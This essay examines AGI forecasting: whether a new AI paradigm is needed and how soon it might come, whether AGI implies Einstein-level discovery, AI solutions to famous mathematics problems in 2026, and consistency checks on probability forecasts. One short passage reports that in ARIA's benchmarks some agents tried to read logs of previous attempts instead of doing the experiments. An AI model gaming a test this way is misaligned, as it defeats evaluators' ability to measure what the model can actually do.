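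Twenty modest improvements might also add up to an AI as different from today's as the transformer was from its predecessors, without any single discovery of that size. The lower bound still holds if the forecaster counts this route as either "current methods" or a "new paradigm". But if "current methods" means today's designs with only more computing power, and "new paradigm" means a single great discovery, gradual change fits neither definition. AGI could then arrive by a route that neither probability includes, and the lower bound would be too high.

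In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander compares AI paradigms to a family tree and asks how far back the first AGI's line would split from that of language models, if it isn't one itself. Neural networks date from the 1950s, the multilayer perceptron (a network with several layers) from 1967, modern deep learning from about 2010 and the transformer from 2017. Alexander expects a late split. He argues that AGI will very likely be a neural network, because the human brain is one, and that it will probably use deep learning.

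According to Alexander, LeCun draws the line between the current paradigm and a new one at the transformer. He thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models. Sarma and colleagues describe his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which would learn abstract representations of the world by observing it instead of by predicting the next piece of text. Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. Both men are prominent critics of language models, but neither is asking the field to abandon deep learning.

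### Whether the next paradigm already exists

Researchers may already have found the method that will lead to AGI without anyone recognising its importance. In that case, the probability of a new paradigm by 2035 is 100%, and the only uncertainty is whether people can develop it in time. The forecaster who gave 60% for AGI and 20% for current methods would then have to give the new method a 50% chance of succeeding in the 80% of futures where current methods fall short.

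Bouchard and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about how long it would take to develop a new paradigm into AGI. Neither expects language models to become AGI. Bouchard gives AGI, in a demanding sense, less than a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2032. He accepts that a better paradigm will come eventually, but thinks one is extremely unlikely to go from conception to a working AGI within seven years. Byrnes thought Bouchard was far too confident, although his own median was somewhat later than 2032. He wrote that he wouldn't have bothered to reply if Bouchard had said "under 20%".

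Byrnes asked readers to imagine being told in 2018 that a method known from one or two papers would, within seven years, attract hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers. They would also be told that the method would pass doctoral exams in every field and solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems, when the best AI of the day couldn't pass a school science test for 13-year-olds. Almost everyone would have called this extremely unlikely, but language models went on to do it. He added that a new paradigm should develop faster now, because researchers have far more computing power and better software than in 2018.

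Bouchard answered that language models hadn't become AGI in those seven years. Even people who expected them to do so generally thought it would take another two to seven, which makes nine to fourteen years in total. Bouchard also offered slower comparisons:

| Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First papers on large language models, 2018 (Byrnes) | Olympiad-level mathematics, 2025 | 7 years |
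| LeCun's research plan, 2022 (Bouchard) | Human-level AI, by LeCun's own guess | At least 12 years |
| Backpropagation, a training method for neural networks, 1970 (Bouchard) | AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made deep learning famous, 2012 | 42 years |
| The first theory of neural networks, 1943 (Bouchard) | AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol, 2016 | 73 years |

Only the comparison with LeCun's plan ends in AGI, and its end point is a guess. The others stop short of AGI, so they don't measure the time it takes to get there. The two longest begin when computers were very slow or barely existed, and much of that time was spent waiting for faster machines, which a new paradigm wouldn't need to do today. The figure for LeCun's plan comes from a 2024 interview in which he said human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more". But Sarma and colleagues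 quote him in the same year as saying "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates, so 12 years isn't a firm minimum even for LeCun.

Bouchard also cited Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who published a research plan in 2022 and gave a 25% chance of "understanding intelligence" by 2030. It isn't clear whether Sutton meant that anyone would have built AGI by then. Bouchard warned readers to treat such dates as goals, because many past predictions in AI had proved too early. Byrnes answered that Sutton doesn't seem to think AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely, and that researchers can also be too pessimistic about their own work. Two years before he achieved powered flight, for example, Wilbur Wright guessed that it was 50 years away.

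Part of the disagreement was about when to start counting. Byrnes accepted that a line of research takes far longer than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to superintelligence, but he argued that the first paper may already be ten or more years old. The forecast for 2032 would then depend on how long the work takes after it stops being obscure, which he guessed might be two years or less. Bouchard replied, "Yeah, maybe. Who knows?"

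That answer is hard to reconcile with a probability below 0.1%. If language models have no chance, then:

P(AGI by 2032) = P(someone finds the right paradigm early enough) × P(it leads to AGI by 2032, given that)

Bouchard called the chance that the right paradigm already exists, or soon will, "basically unknowable". If it is 20%, the probability of fast development would have to be below 0.5% to keep the probability of AGI under Bouchard's limit of 0.1%. Bouchard described the doubt about fast development as an intuition and hadn't put a number on it. If the probability of fast development were 10%, the probability of AGI would be 2%, which is still low but 20 times Bouchard's limit.

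Byrnes is right that the 0.1% is too confident. His own suggestion, to start from about even odds that a paradigm takes seven years or less from obscurity to AGI, rests mainly on the history of language models, so it isn't well supported either. The comparisons range from 7 to 73 years, which is a reason to spread the probability widely. Bouchard also has a good point about funding. Sutton has said that funding for fundamental AI research is hard to get, and it is presumably harder for less famous people with unusual ideas, so the right paper could exist and go undeveloped for years.

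### How long the next paradigm might take to find

If nobody has found the right paradigm yet, a forecaster has to estimate how long finding it will take. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a research agenda on what might follow AGI, lists as an open question what can be anticipated about paradigm shifts. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander estimates the wait without a theory of what the new paradigm will be. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old, so he gives even odds of an equally big advance within another nine years. For an advance as big as deep learning, the figure is sixteen years.

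The rule follows from an assumption about timing. Suppose that *a* years have passed since the last advance of a certain size, and that the whole gap between that advance and the next will be *T* years. If there is no reason to think that the present is early or late in the gap, the fraction that has already passed, *a*/*T*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within *x* more years if *T* is no more than *a* + *x*, which means that the fraction is at least *a*/(*a* + *x*). The chance of that is:

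P(next advance within *x* years) = 1 − *a*/(*a* + *x*) = *x*/(*a* + *x*)

Setting this probability to one half gives *x* = *a*, which is the median. Setting it to one quarter gives 4*x* = *a* + *x*, so *x* = *a*/3. Alexander's 25% dates are therefore three and about five years away, a third rather than half of the medians of nine and sixteen years.

| Size of advance | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | 90% chance within |
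|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |

Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs another advance on this scale should give it a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years, which is about as long as believers in language models expect AGI to take. The need for a new paradigm is therefore a poor reason to expect AGI only in the distant future. But the same rule also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance is more than 27 years away.

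The result depends on which advance counts as the most recent. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a scenario of slow progress in which breakthroughs "on the scale of transformers and reasoning models" come only every few years. That puts reasoning models on the same level as the transformer, whereas Khoja and Hiscott rank them a grade lower. If reasoning models count, the last advance came two years before Alexander's essay, and the rule gives a 25% chance of another within eight months.

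The rule also doesn't use the lengths of earlier gaps, which were very uneven. In 1976, nine years after Alexander's date for the multilayer perceptron, it would have given even odds of an equally big advance within nine years, but modern deep learning took 34. The rule gives a wait that long a probability of 9/43, or 21%, so this one case doesn't refute it. But only two such advances, deep learning and the transformer, came in the 50 years from 1967 to 2017. If they came at random at an average rate of one every 25 years, the chance of another within three years would be about 11%, less than half of Alexander's figure.

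Alexander would reply that the past rate of advances underestimates the present one. He considers the objection that the easy ideas are gone, and answers that fields usually gain researchers as the work gets harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented rate, and AI systems may soon do some of the research themselves. He therefore regards the rule as a useful upper limit on the wait. This is plausible, but *From AGI to ASI* also lists as open questions how much harder AI research gets and how much help from AI would offset that.

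A new paradigm would still need time to turn into AGI. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have, so a lab that believed in a new method could quickly use it to train a very large model. That would shorten the delay, but the next advance might still not be enough for AGI, just as people who think a new paradigm is needed believe the transformer wasn't, great an advance as it was.

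He also expects the search to speed up when it becomes necessary. While bigger language models keep giving better results, companies have little reason to take risks on other approaches. If scaling stopped working, he thinks they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, and then progress would resume at its earlier rate. This assumes that one of the proposals works. Bouchard's examples are a reminder that neural networks were known for decades before they did anything impressive.

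Over the nine years to the end of 2035, Alexander's rule gives a 50% chance of an advance as big as the transformer. That is above the forecaster's minimum of 40%, but well below the 80% needed if only half of new paradigms led to AGI in time. In that case, with the same 20% for current methods, the probability of AGI by 2035 could be at most 20% + 50% × 50%, or 45%. To keep a forecast of 60%, the forecaster would have to believe that new paradigms come faster than the rule implies, perhaps because there are more researchers, or that they lead to AGI more reliably, perhaps because the computing power already exists.

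## Whether AGI means AI that makes paradigm-shifting discoveries in science

Only some definitions of AGI commit a forecaster to expecting AI that could change the basic concepts of a science, as Einstein did. Whether the forecaster must also expect a new way of building AI depends on the definition too.

### Puzzles and revolutions

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a shared framework of concepts, methods and model solutions. When they can't solve a puzzle, they usually suspect their instruments or their own skill before the framework. Occasionally the failures accumulate, someone proposes a different framework, and the field adopts it over some years. A paradigm-shifting discovery changes a science's basic concepts in this way.

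Physicists in the nineteenth century thought light travelled through a substance called the ether, much as sound travels through air. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the two halves along perpendicular paths and looked for the tiny difference in travel time that the Earth's motion through the ether should cause, but didn't find it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how many physicists, including Michelson, kept the ether and assumed something was hiding its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shorten in the direction of travel, which would cancel the expected signal. In 1905 Einstein dropped the ether and changed the concepts of space and time.

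Lorentz was solving a puzzle within the framework that Einstein replaced. Both could explain the missing signal, and Lorentz's finished theory made the same predictions as Einstein's for experiments of this kind, so grading their predictions alone would not have distinguished them. This makes it hard to test an AI for the ability to do what Einstein did, because most tests of AI grade answers.

### What each definition implies

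Suppose AGI means an AI that can match any human at any intellectual task. Working out relativity was an intellectual task, and a human did it, so an AI that couldn't do work of that kind wouldn't be AGI. By the entailment rule:

P(AI can do Einstein's kind of work by the date) ≥ P(AGI by the date)

Anyone who gives this sort of AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 must also give at least a 60% chance that an AI that could have discovered relativity will exist by then. A forecaster who finds that figure absurd should either lower the forecast or acknowledge that it assumed an easier definition.

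Most definitions of AGI in use are easier to meet than one that requires paradigm-shifting discoveries. LEAP requires an AI to match the 90th percentile of professionals, but hardly any physicists in the top tenth ever change the concepts of physics. Even an AI that could do the job of almost every working physicist might be unable to change them, because that job is mostly normal science, which is research within existing concepts.

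| If AGI means an AI that | must it be able to make a paradigm-shifting discovery? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches any human at anything | Yes | Some humans have made them |
| Does every task better than human workers (HLMI) | Yes, if making one counts as a task | A few human workers do it |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as people | Only if people can learn to do it | It may depend on rare talent or luck |
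| Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | "Virtually all" allows exceptions |
| Matches the 90th percentile of professionals | No | Far fewer than one in ten make such discoveries |
| Has the mental abilities of a well-educated adult | No | Nearly all such adults never make one |
| Does one ordinary job | No | The job doesn't require it |

An AI could also make paradigm-shifting discoveries without being AGI. One that was brilliant at theoretical physics and bad at everything else could transform physics without meeting any of these definitions, except perhaps the last, if the job was a theoretical physicist's.

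### Having the ability and making the discovery

Even the most demanding definition of AGI concerns only what an AI could do. To make a paradigm-shifting discovery by a given date, the AI would also need a suitable open problem, enough time, and often new experiments.

A paradigm-shifting discovery depends on earlier work as well as talent. Someone with Einstein's talent could not have discovered special relativity in 1850, because James Clerk Maxwell had not yet published the theory of light that conflicted with older ideas of motion. General relativity also needed the mathematics of curved space, which mathematicians had developed in the nineteenth century out of curiosity.

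Experiments can take much longer than thinking. Astronomers had to wait for an eclipse in 1919 to check general relativity's prediction about the bending of starlight. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012, after building a collider 27 kilometres around. An AI that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would still have had to wait for both, although it might have designed a better collider.

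As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives the most demanding kind of AGI a 60% chance by the end of 2035. If it arrives, there is a 60% chance that some science has a ripe problem, a 50% chance that the AI then finds the right idea in the years remaining, and a 40% chance that scientists test the idea and adopt it before the deadline. The chance of a paradigm shift by this route is:

0.60 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 7.2%

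The same person can therefore consistently give a 60% chance to an AI that could do what Einstein did and about a 7% chance to AGI actually doing it by 2035. The chance of any AI making such a discovery would be somewhat higher than 7%, since an AI that falls short of AGI might make one.

### Hassabis's test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a way to test for the ability without waiting for a new discovery. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that in February 2026 he suggested training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said.

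Taken literally, this makes passing the test enough for AGI, so AGI would be at least as likely as a pass. But in an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he said that AGI requires both the ability to invent hypotheses and consistent performance across all cognitive tasks, and that today's systems lack both. If AGI requires a pass, a pass is at least as likely as AGI. Treating a pass as necessary but not sufficient fits his other remarks better, since a system could derive general relativity and still be too bad at planning a budget to meet the consistency requirement.

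In the same interview, Hassabis asked whether a system that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented the game. AlphaGo found brilliant moves under rules people gave it, but it could not have decided that Go was worth playing.

Hassabis's test would be difficult to run. Existing large models can't be used because their training data includes material about relativity. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes a small attempt by the researcher Michael Hla, who trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Large current models train on trillions of tokens, so a model like Hla's might fail simply because too little pre-1900 text is available to train it.

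The tester also has to avoid giving hints. Einstein started toward general relativity with the thought that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. A tester who asked the AI to consider what that implies for gravity would have done part of Einstein's work for it.

AI agents are also good at finding leaked information. ARIA (2026), Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, built benchmarks in which agents must work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, when old logs or shared folders were visible, some agents tried to read about previous attempts instead of doing the experiments. Agents at least can't have learned the physics of these invented worlds from their training data, because nothing had been written about it.

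General relativity is an especially demanding choice for the test. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, separates three kinds of reasoning: induction (finding patterns in data), deduction (deriving what follows from assumptions) and abduction (proposing a new explanation). He argues that AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction but has no mechanism for abduction. He uses general relativity as his example because Einstein had very little data that called for it. A system that makes discoveries by compressing observations into patterns would have had almost no observations to work from.

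### Wolf's good student

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made the best-known version of the sceptical argument in *The Einstein AI model* in 2025. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre and fit decades of scientific progress into a few years. Wolf instead expected "a country of yes-men on servers" if current trends continued.

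He argued from his own experience. He always got top marks at school and university because he could tell where the teacher was heading and predict the exam questions. As a doctoral student, he found he was a mediocre researcher and struggled to invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He concluded that a genius isn't a good student scaled up and may even be the opposite, since a good student learns to accept what the textbook says, while Copernicus had to go against nearly everything he had read.

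He thought AI companies were training and testing models for the skills of a good student. Benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam consist of very hard questions with known answers, so a model could get full marks even if it never produced a question like "What if everyone is wrong about this?"

Wolf's standard for a paradigm shift is lower than Kuhn's. He thinks such shifts happen once or twice a year and usually win Nobel prizes. One of his examples is Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier's proposal to edit genes with CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Their work gave biologists a very useful tool but left the concept of a gene much as it was. If every shift in Kuhn's sense also meets Wolf's standard, an AI that can make Wolf's kind of shift is at least as likely as one that can make Kuhn's.

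In mathematics, Wolf expected AI to soon produce a proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, but he said this would still be a good student's answer. He said a discovery on Einstein's level would be more like connecting two unrelated fields and opening up a new area of research. A list of solved problems therefore wouldn't refute him. But he also wrote that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts, and that is no longer true. AI has since disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in geometry using a connection between two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related.

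### A million ordinary researchers

A defender of Amodei can reply that no single AI has to be a genius. Millions of people work in science, most never transform their field, and nobody has to identify in advance the few who will. If an AI can do an ordinary researcher's job, a company can run a million copies, and a few of them might transform a field too.

The arithmetic looks encouraging. Suppose an ordinary researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of making a discovery of Wolf's kind in a given year. For a million researchers with independent chances, the probability of at least one discovery is:

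1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

The weak point is the assumption that the copies' chances of success are independent. Human researchers have had different teachers, read different books and disagree with the accepted view for different reasons, whereas copies of one model have all had the same training. If that training prevents one copy from thinking of the necessary idea, it may prevent all of them. Suppose there is a 70% chance of such a shared blind spot. The probability of a discovery then falls from 63% to 19% (30% × 63%), and extra copies cannot raise it above 30%. Using several different models, or giving copies different material to read, would help more than running another million copies of the same model.

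OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, shows what many copies of an AI can do together. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages in the process. If all of them had worked throughout, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total, which would take one person about 440 years at 2,000 hours a year.

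OpenAI also worked around a shared bias. The official problem has four versions. Proving either of two would establish that the flow always stays smooth, and proving either of the others would establish that it can break down. OpenAI assigned the opposing versions to separate groups, so no agent had to go against the prevailing opinion, and people in effect supplied the doubt that Wolf found missing in the models. OpenAI also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then collected the most useful findings and passed them on.

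Assigning copies of an AI to test different assumptions works when someone can list the alternatives. A research manager in 1900 could have assigned one team to assume that there was no ether. It would have been much harder to assign a team to assume that two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another, because hardly anyone had noticed that physicists were assuming otherwise. And if one copy in a million had arrived at relativity, the others would have had to recognise it as better than Lorentz's theory, which made the same predictions. A correct mathematical proof is easier to recognise, since a computer can check it.

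### Ord's objection

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, objected in a July 2026 interview that people treat AI research as if it were all hill-climbing, which means making small changes to an existing design and keeping the ones that improve the score. Copies of an ordinary researcher would be excellent at that. But research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running, noticing where the concepts are confused and, very occasionally, having an idea like connectionism, the proposal to build intelligence from networks of simple units. Ord thinks current AI hasn't shown that it can have such ideas.

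Ord makes a similar point about mathematics. There are infinitely many true statements, nearly all of them boring, so somebody has to choose which ones to prove. He ranks inventing new theories above that, and finds a new branch of mathematics more impressive than the proof of a difficult theorem. Before Claude Shannon created information theory, for example, nobody could have asked an AI to prove a theorem about the capacity of a noisy channel, because the concepts needed to state it didn't exist.

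He accepts that AI might do this soon, but warns against assuming that the latest skill it has learned is the last one it needs. Mathematicians spent about half their time on numerical calculation until calculators took it over. From about 1980, software took over much of their algebra. Each time, mathematicians moved on to other parts of the job, and he thinks the same could happen with proofs.

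AI could transform science in Ord's sense without paradigm shifts. His median forecast for "transformative AI" is 2038, and his definition includes science and technology advancing at least twice as fast as before. AI could conceivably achieve that through normal science alone, by solving existing puzzles in half the time.

### The mathematics of 2026

Shortly after Ord spoke, AI solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics. These results are the best available test of both sides' claims, though they test some claims much better than others.

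On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid that starts at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time, even if the force acting on it is smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the mathematician Diego Córdoba said that ten years earlier "nobody believed" this could happen. Opinion began to change after 2013, when two mathematicians found strong evidence that related equations for frictionless fluids break down inside a cylinder.

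Luis Martínez-Zoroa, a human mathematician, took the boldest step. Most people in the field were using computer simulations to look for a breakdown, but in his 2021 doctoral dissertation he developed a method that didn't use computers at all. He and his supervisor, Córdoba, built an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, which together produce infinite speed. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to one that was not smooth, so the result fell short of the official problem. AI overcame that obstacle for OpenAI and, for the frictionless equations, for Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who worked separately with the help of several companies' models. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from their work. In its announcement, OpenAI denied having seen the work before its release. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out,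 that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Either way, both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, and Quanta Magazine quotes Buckmaster as saying that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

In November Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, so the proof overturned nothing. The proof may contain important new concepts, but few people can judge whether it does. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge released it as millions of lines of computer-checkable code, without a written paper.

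The invariant subspace problem is a decades-old question about operators, which are rules that move the points of a space around. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved operator on a Hilbert space, a certain infinite-dimensional space, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. On 2 December Anthropic released a counterexample that one of its internal models had found. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the formal proof separately, and the rebuilt proof passed three different proof checkers. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for a broader class of spaces, so this one answered an old question in familiar terms.

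In matrix multiplication, AI did overturn a strong expectation. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps with the method taught in school. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many researchers expected it to end up at 2, the lowest possible value because the answer itself has n² entries. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) wrote that opinions about this "boil down to a sense of how the world should be".

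*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI published a method in October for multiplying matrices with exponent 9/4, and a proof in November that no method can beat it. Several mathematicians have since found their own proofs of the October result, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit version of the method. The difference between exponents of 9/4 and 2 is a factor of ten when n = 10,000.

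The November proof also has the best claim to new concepts. It assumes that a faster method exists, then uses that method to shrink a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network is smaller than a separate theorem allows. To track the shrinking, it gives each mathematical object a "price" that behaves like a distance, which turns a question about counting multiplications into one about geometry. If mathematicians adopt this approach and find new questions to ask with it, people may one day describe it as the start of a new framework, but after less than two weeks it is too early to know.

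| Problem | What most experts expected | What AI found | Effect on the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth flow until about ten years ago, then divided | Flow can break down | Completed a human strategy |
| Riemann hypothesis | True | True | Unknown, as the proof is so long |
| Invariant subspaces | A counterexample was already known for broader spaces | A counterexample | None so far |
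| Matrix multiplication | Exponent 2 | Exponent 9/4 | Possibly a useful new concept |

None of these results is yet a paradigm shift by Kuhn's standard, because in every case AI answered a question that people had already posed, in terms they had already defined. Even a surprising answer can leave the existing framework in place. Researchers who expected an exponent of 2 had to change their minds about its value, but the concept of an exponent stayed the same and all their earlier theorems still hold.

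The results are much weaker evidence that AI *can't* make a paradigm-shifting discovery. The companies chose famous open problems because solving them would impress people and a computer could check the answers. OpenAI gave its agents the problem statement. Nobody seems to have spent millions of dollars asking 10,000 agents to invent a branch of mathematics, and it isn't obvious how anyone would score the attempt. Wolf and Ord are right that AI hasn't demonstrated this ability, but this year's achievements hardly tested it.

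They do count against a broader scepticism about AI's originality. Disproving a conjecture requires inventing a new object, such as OpenAI's spiralling vortex or Anthropic's operator. Zahavy would presumably class checking these objects as deduction, but thinking of them looks at least a little like the leap he says AI can't make.

### What the experts had forecast

A year earlier, between August and September, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts to forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Only one had a recognised solution by 2025.

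| By the end of | Median expert | Dan Mayland, superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% |

AI solved one Millennium Prize Problem within a year of the survey and another two months later, but that doesn't mean the forecasting question has resolved. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland explains that the Clay Institute has to recognise the solution, which it does only after the solution has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. He therefore gave 2027 a probability close to zero. A solution published in September 2026 can't count before September 2028, and a solution has to be published by the end of 2028 to count for the 2030 question.

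If AI only assists, a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. For Navier–Stokes, the panel would have to separate AI's contribution from the earlier work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

The median of 10% for 2027 suggests that many experts missed the waiting rule and were forecasting when AI would find a solution. Judged on that event, they were too cautious. One surprise can't show that a 10% forecast was wrong, but the panel has underestimated AI on other benchmarks too. Seventeen Metaculus forecasters gave a median of December 2035, slightly earlier than the experts' figures imply, although their question required the AI to work independently. The Navier–Stokes proof might not meet that condition, because OpenAI's staff chose the problem and redirected the agents.

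Experts with low forecasts told LEAP that solving a Millennium problem would require "deep conceptual breakthroughs" and perhaps an entirely new kind of AI. One specialist wrote that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. The optimists often cited Hassabis's statement in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year and a half. Another company solved one first, at about the time he predicted.

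Most of the conceptual work on Navier–Stokes was already in print by 2023, and what remained was a very hard puzzle. The pessimists had treated a Millennium problem as a test of conceptual creativity, and they wrongly assumed that this one still needed a deep conceptual breakthrough. They may still have been right that AI in 2025 couldn't make such breakthroughs. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe how its internal model works, so they may also have been right that a new kind of AI was needed.

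The same mistake could affect forecasts about AGI. People often choose a famous achievement as a stand-in for the ability they care about, and then AI achieves it by other means. Solving a Millennium problem was a clear milestone with an agreed judge, but it turned out that an AI could do it without making paradigm-shifting discoveries.

### If AI finds the next AI paradigm

The lower bound on the probability of a new AI paradigm applies to any forecaster who doubts that current methods will be enough for AGI. An AI that could do an AI researcher's job might find that paradigm, so people would not necessarily have to find it before AGI could follow.

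Suppose that in 2030 current methods produce an AI that can do an AI researcher's job. In 2032 that AI discovers a new way of building AI, and in 2034 the new method yields a system that learns any skill as efficiently as a person. Two people who agree on all these events and dates could still disagree about when AGI arrived. Someone who defines AGI by the researcher's job would say that it arrived in 2030 without a new paradigm and then discovered one, while someone who defines it by human-like learning would say that it arrived in 2034 and needed a new paradigm.

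For the forecaster with the more demanding definition, the minimum probability of a new paradigm is the same whoever finds it. What changes is how that probability should be estimated, because it now depends on a forecast about jobs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2032. If it can, the chance of a new paradigm by the end of 2035 is 70%, and if it can't, the chance is 40%. Then:

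P(new paradigm) = 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 55%

Ord's objection matters most for the 70%. If automated researchers are only good at hill-climbing, they may add little to the 40%, because a new method usually starts out worse than the old one. A researcher who kept only the changes that immediately improved results would have abandoned neural networks long before they worked well.

Whether AGI must make such discoveries also depends on which job defines it. Most AI researchers never find a new paradigm, so an AI could replace an ordinary researcher without being able to find one. The AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher is more demanding, since a company would have to prefer the AI to the best human team in the world. That team might well include people who could invent the next transformer, and a company that gave them up would presumably want an AI that could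 do the same.

An AI could test a paradigm-shifting idea more easily in AI research than in physics. A new way of building AI is a program, so an automated researcher can write it, train a small version and measure how well it learns, all inside a data centre. Testing a new theory in physics may require a collider or an eclipse. An AI might therefore find a new AI paradigm years before it could change the concepts of physics, and a forecaster can consistently give the first a high probability and the second a low one.

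## Checking one forecaster's numbers for consistency

A set of probabilities is consistent if it breaks no rule of probability. Anyone can check this as soon as a forecaster states the numbers, whereas checking their accuracy has to wait for the events. Suppose a policy analyst who works remotely gives these probabilities for the end of 2035:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI can do my job | 80% |
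| AI can do 90% of remote jobs | 55% |
| AI can do every cognitive task as well as the best humans ("top-level AI") | 60% |
| Current methods are enough to produce top-level AI | 15% |
| Someone finds a new AI paradigm | 25% |

Each number sounds reasonable on its own, and the analyst might have given them months apart. Language models that make forecasts have the same problem, because people usually ask them one question at a time. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-mini on pairs of questions in which one event implied the other. In 27% of the pairs based on questions from forecasting websites, the model clearly broke the rule that an event can't be more likely than one it implies.

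### The two faults

The analyst also breaks the entailment rule. If cognitive tasks include deciding what to do next, remote jobs consist of cognitive tasks, so top-level AI could do at least 90% of those jobs. The remaining 10% leaves room for jobs that the law reserves for people. Top-level AI therefore can't be more likely than AI that can do 90% of remote jobs, but the analyst gives the first a 60% chance and the second only 55%.

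Whether these numbers are inconsistent depends on what the analyst meant by "can do". If an AI must cost no more than a human to count as doing a remote job, but top-level AI can cost any amount, then top-level AI does not entail AI that can do a remote job, and the numbers may be consistent. But the analyst meant no cost limit in either case, so this explanation does not apply.

The other fault is that the analyst's probability for a new paradigm is too low to fit the other numbers. Top-level AI has to come from current methods or a new paradigm, so the probabilities for those two must add up to at least the 60% given to top-level AI. They add up to only 40%, with 15% for current methods and 25% for a new paradigm, so the new paradigm needs at least 60% − 15%, or 45%.

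The analyst may also have meant that, in futures where top-level AI arrives, current methods produce it 15% of the time. The chance that they produce it by 2035 would then be 15% of 60%, or 9%. The new paradigm would need at least a 51% chance of producing it by then, which makes the inconsistency worse.

### Why 80% for the analyst's own job is no fault

The analyst can consistently give an 80% chance to AI doing one remote job and a 55% chance to it doing 90% of remote jobs, because AI might learn to write policy briefs long before it can do most other remote work.

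An AI could also be able to do 90% of remote jobs but not the analyst's, perhaps because that job depends on off-the-record conversations with officials. Neither event entails the other, so the analyst could even have put the probability of AI being able to do the job below 55%.

The two probabilities add up to 135%, so the chance that both events happen is at least 35%. It can't exceed 55%, the smaller of the two probabilities. The chance that AI can do 90% of remote jobs but not the analyst's is therefore between zero and 20%.

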